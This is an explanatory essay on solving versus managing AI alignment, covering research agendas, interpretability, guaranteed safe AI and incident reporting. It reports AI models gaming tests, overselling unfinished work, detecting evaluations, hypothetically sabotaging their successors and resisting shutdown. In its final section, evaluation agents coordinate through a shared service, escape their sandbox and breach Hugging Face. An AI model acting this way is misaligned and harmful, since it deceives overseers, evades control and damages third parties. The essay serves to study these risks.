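# Solving or managing AI alignment: how the choice changes research and institutional priorities

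## What is the difference between solving alignment and managing it?

AI alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and not act against them. This is hard because developers train these systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. They first train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to predict a vast quantity of human text (pretraining). They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The score only approximates what people want, and a model can learn to earn it in ways nobody intended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model from the AI company Anthropic, tended to cheat to get its code past automated tests. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines a misaligned AI as one whose behaviour departs from relevant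 human values, instructions, goals or intent. Misuse, where a person uses AI to cause harm, is a separate problem.

Researchers and companies disagree about whether alignment is a problem that can be solved or a continuing risk that has to be managed. People who hold the first view think a solution should be found before anyone builds the most powerful systems or comes to rely on them. On the second view, somebody has to watch, reduce and correct the risk for as long as powerful AI is in use.

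According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, many people in AI thought for most of the 2010s that humanity might have to solve alignment at the first attempt or face extinction. Leading systems then learned by trial and error in simulated environments. AlphaGo Zero mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, and it was unclear how anyone would teach such a system human values. Language models changed this outlook because they pick up a working understanding of human values from their training text. They have also come in many successive versions, so developers have had the chance to correct one model's faults in the next.

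### What a solution would include

Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, defines a solution in terms of two goals. One is safety, by which he means avoiding a loss of control. Control is lost when AI systems seek power that neither their designers nor their users meant them to have, and become the dominant actors on the planet because nobody managed to correct them. The other goal is access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task. Pursuing these benefits can put people's safety at risk, and Carlsmith considers this tension the core of the problem. In his sense, people have solved it once they have built superintelligent AI agents and can safely draw out their most useful abilities, without losing control along the way.

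The definition requires only that people could have the benefits of superintelligent AI. If the AI could cure cancer and nobody chose to use it for that, the problem would still count as solved. The AI also doesn't have to share its developers' values, as long as they can restrain it and still get good work out of it.

Carlsmith also describes ways of staying safe without a solution. People could avoid the problem by never building superintelligent agents and looking for similar benefits elsewhere, such as from enhanced human cognition. Or they could handle it by building such agents but using them only in restricted ways. He would accept losing or delaying some of the benefits if safety required it.

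Carlsmith's account deliberately leaves out much of what readers may take "solve" to mean. He does not ask for methods that would keep working up to the most powerful AI that physics allows. He reasons that people who had safely reached the first superintelligent systems could get those systems' help with the next ones, and that if those systems could not find a safe way to go further, unaided humans would hardly have done better. He also does not require that a careful developer be able to keep pace with a reckless one using almost no extra resources, or that an AI fully share the values people would endorse after ideal reflection. Nor does the solution have to be permanent, and one developer could solve the problem in his sense while a rogue system built by someone else was already loose. He admits that it sounds odd to solve a problem and fail on it later, but he thinks it is also a mistake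 to want to secure the whole future in advance.

In this version of the solution view, alignment is solved at a definite point, but plenty of work remains afterward. From then on, people can do that work with help from trustworthy AI that is smarter than they are.

### Why others expect no solution

In *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, Nate Sharpe argues that alignment is probably an endless process of negotiation and correction rather than something that can be solved once. He caricatures a solution as a paper called "Alignment is All You Need", which everyone implements and which brings lasting harmony between humans and machines. In his view, this would require reducing the aims of an advanced AI, and the human aims it should serve, to a finite set of elements. But "what we want" has no single owner, and the candidates for "we" conflict with one another. People, AI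 systems and their surroundings will also keep changing. Sharpe compares the hope of solving alignment to hoping for a single paper on how to achieve permanent marital bliss. He calls alignment a "wicked problem", a 1970s planning theory term for an open-ended problem with ambiguous requirements, where attempted remedies often have unwanted consequences. He still wants researchers to produce the best alignment techniques they can, and expects those techniques to contribute to the ongoing process.

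One reader of the essay defended a narrow technical meaning of "solving alignment", but conceded that this meaning might be useless in practice and agreed with the rest. Another noted that most societies already have a workable answer to "aligned to whom": adults may run their own lives until they start to harm others. These objections have some force. Sharpe's argument is strongest against a solution that would fix human values permanently, a standard Carlsmith also rejects. Preventing an AI from seizing power against everyone's wishes does not require agreement about the good life. The essay does establish that a technique that works today may become inadequate when the systems or their uses change.

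The forum essay *Non-termination* goes further and treats AI risk as a structural condition with no end state. It argues that safeguards decay as the system around them adapts, until human approval becomes a ritual and oversight no longer affects what happens. By its own account, alignment mechanisms that last and maintain themselves without continual adaptation would be evidence against this view. That is a fair test, but methods that need constant revision are not yet evidence for the view, because one would expect them equally if alignment were a solvable problem that researchers were still working on.

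OpenAI reached a management position from practice. Its statement, which appeared by early March 2025, says the company used to picture artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a person, as a sudden break. If that were so, OpenAI reasons, people could only practise for the decisive moment, and it would make sense to treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to deserve. The company now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make each one safe is to learn from the one before. It therefore practises "iterative deployment", which means releasing a model, studying how it behaves in the world, and applying the lessons to the next. The company doubts that any single measure will be "the solution", so it stacks several defences, as aviation and nuclear power do, so that an accident happens only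 if all of them fail.

Nolan (2025) collected the objections for Fortune in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, liked most of the statement but disputed its account of GPT-2, which the company at first held back in 2019. He said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one, which was already iterative deployment and had nothing to do with expecting a sudden break. He worried more about the burden of proof, because he read the statement as suggesting that the company should keep shipping unless people who raise concerns show overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that learning by release works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small, and he doubted that OpenAI's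 releases would always meet those conditions. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, called the approach reckless experimenting on the public.

Trager's point matters most to the argument, because learning from the current model protects people from the next one only to the extent that the two are similar. OpenAI also earns money from releasing models, which is a reason to scrutinize any theory that release makes everyone safer, though the theory could still be right.

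### How the views lead to different priorities

The practical disagreements come down to when the work is done, what counts as evidence of safety, and who has to act.

People who expect alignment to be solved need the solution before the systems that require it arrive. They have reason to fund research early, even if it may have no product use for years, and to value delays in building more powerful AI because these give researchers more time. People who expect to manage alignment indefinitely need funding for as long as the systems run, since a monitoring team that disbands after a successful launch is of little use if new users and tools arrive the next month.

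People who aim to solve alignment want a reason to believe that a method will work on systems more capable than any yet tested, which draws them to theory and guarantees. People who aim to manage it rely on a record of what the model did in tests and in use, which faults appeared, and whether the repairs lasted. Such a record is a good guide to common failures but a much poorer guide to disasters that have never happened.

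Solving and managing alignment differ in who must act. A research group could in principle find a solution on its own, and Carlsmith's definition is met if a single developer does so. Managing alignment takes more than one group. OpenAI holds that no single organisation can ensure that AGI is safe, and that industry, universities, governments and the public all share the responsibility.

| | Solution view | Management view |
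|---|---|---|
| When is the work done? | When people can use the most powerful systems safely, ideally before anyone depends on them | Never, while powerful AI is in use |
| What counts as evidence of safety? | An explanation of why a method will hold for systems that do not yet exist | A record of tests, incidents and repairs, from training through to everyday use |
| Who has to act? | Chiefly researchers; one successful group might be enough | Developers, operators, outside assessors, governments and the public |
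| Typical spending | Theory, guarantees, basic understanding of how models work | Incident learning, repeated evaluation, capable organisations, standing oversight |

### Where people stood in 2026

Many people hold a mixture of these views. OpenAI's statement emphasizes learning by release, but it also calls for alignment methods that improve as models grow more intelligent, which is an aim of the solution view. In 2025, Anthropic described a procedure that makes management part of alignment research. Staff audit a model several times during training, look for the rough cause when they see signs of misalignment, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. They stop when, as best they can tell, the model is well aligned, or change plans if they keep failing in the same way.

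Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is perhaps the clearest example of someone with a mixed view. In his post of 22 January 2026, *Alignment is not solved*, he reported steady improvement on what he considers the best available measure, automated auditing. One AI agent tries to provoke the model into misbehaving in an invented scenario, such as one where it is about to be shut down, and another AI judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released that May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Fairly simple additions to the training data had almost eliminated one class of misbehaviour. Leike expects models to become more capable in a continuous way, so he thinks developers can adjust their safeguards with each new model.

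He also wrote that the field was still doing alignment "on easy mode", because people could understand what the models produced. Once they can't, many current methods will no longer work the same way, and he calls that the hard, unsolved part of the problem. His plan, which resembles a smaller version of Carlsmith's milestone, is to build an AI that is about as good as humans at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, then let it work on superintelligence. A reader commented under the post that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, but research done by copies of one model, or by closely related models, could contain the same subtle error throughout, with nobody independent to catch it.

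Adrià Garriga-Alonso drew a bolder conclusion from the same progress. Transformer reports that he left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* he argues that AI which does what people intend is "basically happening", though he says he is not fully convinced. His main reason is that developers can survive many failures at alignment and learn from them, as engineers do from a fallen bridge. This requires that no new model gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and he thinks none will, because new models need so much capital and progress has been smooth. He thought that Anthropic should continue alignment work and that most others could turn to something else.

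Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, agrees in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current models are pretty well aligned. Replying to Garriga-Alonso, he questioned whether the decisive failure would be as visible as a bridge collapse. Developers will probably use each model to help design its successor. A misaligned model could quietly sabotage that work so that the successor served the model's aims instead of the developers', and developers who didn't notice the sabotage couldn't learn from it. The model would not need the power to take over anything itself.

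According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, has written that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%, and that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". If he is right, more safety work is worthwhile whether or not a final solution exists.

Greenblatt is also less impressed than Leike by the models themselves. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), he described how Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they had not, mostly on long tasks whose results are hard to check. He thought it about 70% likely that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, but very likely that something similar would persist wherever even experts struggle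 to judge the output. He acknowledges that his way of using the models is unusual and pushes them to their limits. Even so, he found Opus 4.5, which scored so well in Anthropic's automated audits, noticeably worse in use than the company's published description had led him to expect.

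## What does research aimed at a solution consist of?

Research aimed at a solution tries to explain why a model behaves as it does, in order to prevent surprises like the one Greenblatt had with Claude Opus 4.5. With a good enough explanation, people could predict how the model, or a more capable successor, would behave in situations nobody has tested. Some researchers look for general theories of agents and learning. Others want mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do to the world. A larger group works on interpretability, which means examining the internals of trained models to find out how they work.

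### Theories of agents and learning

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents, meaning systems that choose actions by how well those actions serve a goal. In textbook decision theory, the agent is outside the world it reasons about and has a fixed list of options. But an AI system runs on a computer inside that world, might rewrite its own code, and might have to deal with copies of itself. Researchers in agent foundations want definitions and theorems that would apply to such a system however capable it became.

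The problem of shutting an agent down shows why this is hard. Suppose an agent scores 10 points for finishing a job and nothing if its operators switch it off first. It does better if it keeps them away from the switch. Its designers could also award 10 points for being shut down, but then the agent does better by provoking its operators into switching it off if the job has any chance of failing. A solution would be a scoring rule under which the agent works normally, neither prevents nor provokes shutdown, and builds the same restraint into any successor it designs. Researchers have proposed several such rules, but none has won general acceptance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that did most to start the field, turned to policy and public communication in 2024. Even a proof that a rule works would not show how closely a trained language model resembles an agent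 that maximises a fixed score.

Singular learning theory starts from the learning process instead. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) produce the same behaviour. In this theory, a learner that follows the rules of Bayesian probability and has seen *n* examples assigns the highest probability to the solution with the lowest value of roughly *nL* + λ log *n*, where *L* is the solution's average error and λ, the learning coefficient, measures its complexity.

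Suppose a crude solution has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 5, and a better one has an error of 0.05 and a λ of 50. After 1,000 examples, the theory favors the crude solution, which scores about 135 against 395 (lower is better). After 100,000, it favors the better one, which scores about 5,576 against 10,058. The theory therefore predicts that learning can go through stages, with abrupt changes from one kind of solution to another. Timaeus, a nonprofit research group, estimates λ at intervals during the training of language models to find when they acquire new internal structure. If this worked well enough, developers could tell whether a network had learned the rule they intended or one that merely agrees with it on the training data, and could choose data to steer the network toward the intended rule. The main weakness is that the theorem describes an ideal Bayesian learner, and companies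 train their models by a different procedure.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), another nonprofit, works on the narrower question of how often a given model would do something catastrophic. Running the model many times and counting the catastrophes would almost certainly miss one that happens once in a trillion runs. ARC wants an algorithm that works out the probability from the network's parameters and an explanation of their structure, without anyone having to observe the event.

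ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the potential saving with a hypothetical example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold together, each holds once in a million runs, and the explanation shows that they are independent. The chance of catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸. A tester would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate that directly, but only about three million to estimate the three conditions separately. ARC does not intend people to read these explanations, which could be as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible. They are "heuristic" because instead of strict proof they use reasonable approximations, such as treating two quantities as independent until someone finds a reason not to.

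ARC also rules out the assumption, which ordinary testing depends on, that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a program has returned 1 on a hundred random inputs, but its known structure suggests an average of 0. A tester would estimate the average at 1. ARC's estimator would count those hundred results but still estimate an average of 0 for all the other inputs until it had a structural reason to change that estimate. This makes sense for a model that may have learned to behave well whenever it seems to be under test.

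ARC has obtained a concrete result with this approach. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple networks with random parameters. Starting from the known distribution of inputs, they calculated an approximate description of the network's activity layer by layer until they reached the output. They proved that, for networks of fixed depth and under some technical conditions, the method reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers, each 256 units wide, it beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events being estimated became rarer, which is encouraging for estimating the risk of rare disasters.

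But a network with random parameters hasn't learned anything, and any dangerous structure would come from training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes recording new structure as it forms during training and using that record to improve the estimate. It acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also spent little time deciding which behaviour the finished method should reward.

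*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an essay by David Matolcsi with an attached discussion, describes a further difficulty. An explanation of a model is limited in size, and a search for a good one will naturally favour whatever makes the model perform well. Scheming, in which a model hides its aims until it can act on them, might contribute nothing to performance and so be left out. Someone who had since returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the organisation now had much clearer answers to most of the questions raised in the discussion, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

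Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and came back to run it in 2026, estimates in *Returning to ARC* that there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that people could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He considers ARC the best single backup plan for that case, but gives it only about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. The plan depends on two assumptions. He thinks it very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than producing the behaviour was. He expects the next few years of this work to cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

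Christiano also gives a good argument against his own project. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could in principle keep working up to superhuman AI, but that people lose control anyway because they apply those methods badly. In that case, more careful management would help, and ARC's theory would arrive too late or not be needed. But if ARC's approach doesn't work, he thinks there is a good chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, which is unusually fast for a theory project.

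Governments now pay for some of this theory. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, runs a fund called the Alignment Project. The fund's research agenda includes complexity theory, game theory and learning theory, as well as more practical subjects such as interpretability.

### Guarantees and what they leave out

Some researchers want proofs because a heuristic estimate can be wrong even when no one has made a mistake. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) argues that once an AI system passes some threshold of risk or capability, its developers should have to supply evidence that justifies high confidence in its safety, as operators of critical infrastructure do. It proposes building that evidence from three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which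 effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification in the world the model describes, and produces a proof that others can inspect.

For example, an AI might set the dose on a hospital drug pump once an hour. In the world model, the pump delivers whatever dose the AI chooses, and the sensor that measures the patient's blood gives a badly wrong reading at most once in a million hours. The specification allows at most a 1% chance of an overdose in a year. The verifier proves that the AI chooses a safe dose for every accurate reading, so an overdose can happen only if the sensor fails. A year has 8,760 hours, so the chance of an overdose in a year is at most 8,760 × 0.000001, or about 0.9%, and the system passes.

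The proof is much stronger than a test record because it covers every reading the sensor could give, including ones no tester would have tried. But it depends on the assumed failure rate. If the sensor actually fails ten times in a million hours, the bound rises to about 9% and the pump no longer meets its specification, even though the proof contains no error. The proof also doesn't cover a nurse who connects the wrong drug or, because the specification mentions only overdoses, a dose too small to work.

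The main objection to guaranteed safe AI, which generalises from cases like this, is that a proof about a model of the world may not hold in the world itself. If the engineers think there is a 5% chance that their world model is wrong in some way that matters, the best bound they can justify for the real pump is about 5.9%. Nearly all of that comes from doubt about the model, which a more rigorous proof would not reduce. The problem is harder for a general-purpose AI than for a drug pump, because the AI talks to millions of people and writes software for them, and nobody knows how to describe mathematically how all those people will respond.

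Defenders of the approach accept that a proof depends on its assumptions, but reply that it at least makes them open to examination. In her May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann writes that as proof becomes automated, trust concentrates in the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which people will need new tools to audit. The mathematics can also represent uncertainty about the world model itself, including uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. Monitors can check the model against incoming observations while the system runs, and a certified system can include a simpler backup controller. The pump could compare its sensor with a second one and fall back to a fixed low dose whenever the two disagreed.

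This is a good reply for a pump, a power grid or a piece of software, whose surroundings engineers understand well. In an earlier programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, formally verified components on real systems, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attack by testers. I would not be as confident about an AI that affects the world mainly through human beliefs and institutions. Checks made while the system runs also bring back much of the work involved in the management view, since somebody has to watch the monitors and revise the model when it no longer matches the world.

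Ammann directs the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, the Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Under its original thesis of early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build political agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and focuses on making society more resilient.

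The technical plan changed too. ARIA had intended to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme's tools. David Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved so fast that he expected many of the necessary abilities to emerge without such a team. With the application deadline close, he thought it more likely than not that no team would deserve the money. ARIA cancelled the strand and moved its £18 million to an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to write and check formal proofs.

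The programme, which ends in late 2027, now applies those tools first to cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Such a firewall would be useful against AI-assisted attackers, and it suits the method because engineers can specify what it should block. But verifying a firewall falls far short of proving that a general-purpose AI is safe. Ammann says one of the programme's open questions is how well alignment methods will keep working as AI advances, because how much AI can help people prove things still depends partly on how reliable the AI is.

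In January 2026, according to Transformer, Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment made no further progress. Current models had turned out better aligned than he expected, and he was optimistic about using trusted, weaker models to help people oversee stronger ones. This is one person's judgement, and a 5% chance of extinction would still be terrible. But Dalrymple is a leading advocate of guarantees, and his new estimate suggests that he no longer thinks survival depends on having them first.

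### Understanding models from the inside

While ARC wants explanations that an algorithm can use, most interpretability researchers want explanations that people can understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says the field aims to understand the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities, to reach concrete scientific and engineering goals. Researchers look for *features*, patterns of internal activity that match something a person would recognise, and for *circuits*, the sets of components that turn features into behaviour. The most ambitious version of the project would explain an entire network this way. A developer could then see whether a model was scheming by looking at how it reached its answers, even if its behaviour was perfect.

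Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's founding figures, came to think its most ambitious vision was probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025. At the end of that year, Nanda's team explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy et al., 2025). The paper recommends choosing a problem that matters for making AGI go well, finding a task on today's models that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first.

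Their main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models whose audit results had encouraged Leike. The model showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers compared the network's internal activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts, extracted a pattern associated with being tested, and subtracted that pattern while the model ran. The rate then rose to about 8%. The researchers were able to fix the test even though they understood only a little of what was going on inside the model.

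Nanda's team had spent much of 2024 on a more elaborate tool, the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network trained to rewrite the first one's activity as a combination of a few recognisable features. The team measured progress mainly by how accurately the rewritten version reproduced the original activity, and later concluded that this was a poor guide to whether the tool was useful. The team had expected detectors built from such features to hold up better in unfamiliar situations, but on the whole the detectors did not. On Sonnet 4.5, sparse autoencoders did no better than the single pair of prompts. Other obstacles look just as hard to overcome. For instance, when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which hides what the disabled part was doing.

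Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the larger goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares studying a model through its outward behaviour to looking for a bug by printing a few values at a time, when a debugger would expose several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that people who know why a method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. That matters because AGI will probably look very different from current models.

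In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads (components that carry information between words), each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in sparsely connected models it trained from scratch rather than in an existing model. Gao hopes the approach can eventually produce a fully interpretable model on the level of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. The field still has far to go, as he reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers have devised. He takes this as a sign that the field has a clear way to measure improvement.

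One commenter on Gao's essay doubted that the goal was coherent. A large model contains far more detail than anyone can hold in mind, and being certain of a single answer about it would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could overturn that answer. If ambitious researchers would settle for answers that are more reliable but not certain, the commenter saw little reason to distinguish them from pragmatic researchers. He still wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue, because they are more likely to apply to very different future systems.

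The two camps disagree less than their essay titles suggest. Nanda's team argues only that an additional researcher will usually achieve more on practical problems, not that ambitious work should stop. I think the Sonnet 4.5 case supports them for the models developers have to assess now, but less so for the superhuman systems that worry Leike. People may be unable to judge the output of those systems, which may also have learned to disguise their internal activity. Training a model against an interpretability tool can teach it that disguise, and a tool that explains only part of the network leaves more room for it. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano groups ARC's work with interpretability ambitious enough to keep working when models are trained against it, though he thinks ARC's approach is more likely to succeed.

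### Do machine-written proofs make this work cheaper?

Much of this research would benefit from a large supply of cheap, trustworthy mathematics. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems from First Proof, a test of whether AI can write correct proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review, which is slow and expensive. Programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, can do much of the checking. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the last by fixed rules, so people need to trust Lean's small core but not the proof's author.

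AI systems have since become much better at producing such proofs. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, each of which solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. OpenAI said that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in computing charges, according to a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That figure excludes the labour of the people who worked with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts. The model then translated the arguments into formal proofs. Readers can rely on these proofs to the extent that the formal statements match the claims in the manuscripts, and mathematicians still have to check that they do.

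The verifier's part of guaranteed safe AI should therefore take much less human effort. Formal verification has been impractical for large systems because the effort of proof grew so quickly with their size, but AI can now supply much of that effort. Dalrymple pointed out in his interview with ARIA that a proof checker is also harder to cheat than a set of software tests, since a proof has to cover every case and not just the ones somebody thought to test. This partly answers the worry that copies of one model doing alignment research would all make the same subtle mistake, because a proof checker such as Lean would reject a faulty step even if every copy agreed on it.

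Lean would also accept a valid proof of the wrong property. An AI could prove in minutes that the hospital pump never gives an overdose, but the proof would not rule out doses that are too small. People have to decide what the specification should include and whether the world model is accurate, and faster proofs do little to help with either.

The famous open problems of mathematics have also been stated precisely, unlike much of alignment theory. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", the word it uses for the kind of reasoning its estimators must follow. It hopes to detect when a model has reached good results for the wrong reasons, but nobody has turned that hope into a precise conjecture that an AI could try to prove. Much of agent foundations has the same problem. Christiano thinks AI may go on producing "slop" in conceptual research for some time, even as it speeds up everything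 else, but he is hiring someone to automate as much of the work on ARC's better-defined problems as possible.

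## What does it take to learn from AI incidents?

People who expect to manage alignment indefinitely depend more on learning from past failures than do researchers who hope to rule out failures in advance through theories and proofs. Past failures include incidents, in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its authorisation, and near misses, in which luck or a safeguard prevents harm.

### The learning loop in aviation

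Suppose a pilot lines up to land on a taxiway full of waiting aircraft, notices at the last moment and climbs away. Nobody is hurt, but the next pilot may not notice in time. For the industry to learn from this, someone has to detect the mistake, report it to people who can act on it, and preserve the radar tracks and cockpit recordings before newer data overwrite them. Investigators then work out why the pilot confused the taxiway with the runway, and share what they find with other airports. The airport fixes the cause, perhaps with different lighting, and later checks that pilots have stopped making the mistake. If any of these steps fails, the mistake may happen again even if the others are done well. New lighting may not help, for example, if the investigators misunderstood why the pilot was confused.

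American aviation separates the regulator from the body that collects incident reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines and can punish them, which gives a pilot a reason to keep quiet. Since 1975, aviation workers have been able to report instead to NASA, which has no power over them. NASA removes details that would identify the person reporting, and with certain exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) attributes the system's success to these protections and to the FAA's decision to involve the industry in its design. NASA has received more than two million reports and has learned things from them that no other source revealed.

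Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, has no regulatory authority and is insulated from politics. It lets outside experts and interested companies take part in its inquiries, and companies cooperate partly because they get access to the findings.

### What other industries suggest for AI

In a study presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Wei and Heim describe the design of a reporting system along seven dimensions. The study covers nine safety-critical American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

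| Dimension | Options | NASA's aviation system |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, employees, governments | Aviation workers, to an agency that does not regulate them |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Includes hazards that have harmed nobody |
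| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | NASA removes identifying details |
| What follows a report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | NASA gives the industry feedback on hazards |

In the fourth row, a hazard is a dangerous condition in the system itself. It becomes a situation once the system is in surroundings where the condition could do damage.

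Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both learning and accountability. People will stop reporting their own mistakes if the reports lead to fines, so a government that wants both may need a separate system for each.

Near misses are worth collecting because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A reporting rule that covered only major harm would have missed over 99% of those incidents.

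Mandatory rules need exact wording. Some American states required companies to disclose data breaches but exempted encrypted data, and companies did not disclose breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

Aviation's voluntary system has also proved hard to copy. NASA runs a similar one for railways, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation system would transfer easily to AI. Competition discourages developers from sharing technical information. The industry has almost no labour unions, which help to run some of the FAA's other programmes. And a general-purpose model can cause harm in many industries at once.

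Much of the public record of AI incidents is currently in volunteer projects such as the AI Incident Database, which collects submissions from the public and publishes those that pass its filter. These databases show what kinds of harm occur. But most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society rather than AI companies, and the entries often lack the information needed to learn from a case. An outsider can usually describe what a model did, but not how the company trained it or what instructions it had. The databases are also a poor guide to how common a failure is, because a rise in entries might only mean that journalists have become more interested.

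The industry group Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange about dangers among companies, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a defined threshold. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage and recovering from it. The Forum wants mandatory reporting to have a narrow, precise trigger and thinks voluntary sharing is generally better for near misses and early warnings. Its members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, most of which would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in a narrow trigger. The argument may still be right, but that interest is a reason to test it on a real case.

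### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off safeguards that its products normally have, to see the models' full abilities. It ran the models as agents, which work through long tasks with software tools, and intended each one to work alone without internet access. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal service, which they also used to get onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took credentials, private code and some internal data.

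*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and Ryan Greenblatt joined them from Redwood Research. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day in August and called the breach the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an attack without authorisation.

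OpenAI had several chances to detect the problem earlier. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were again using the shared service to communicate. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The service crashed on 4 July, and the next day responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it.

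They took the service offline, closed the routes they knew about and reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and within about a day agents had found another way onto the internet. The repair had fixed one security hole without making the agents any less likely to look for another. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not then know about the message board or understand its importance.

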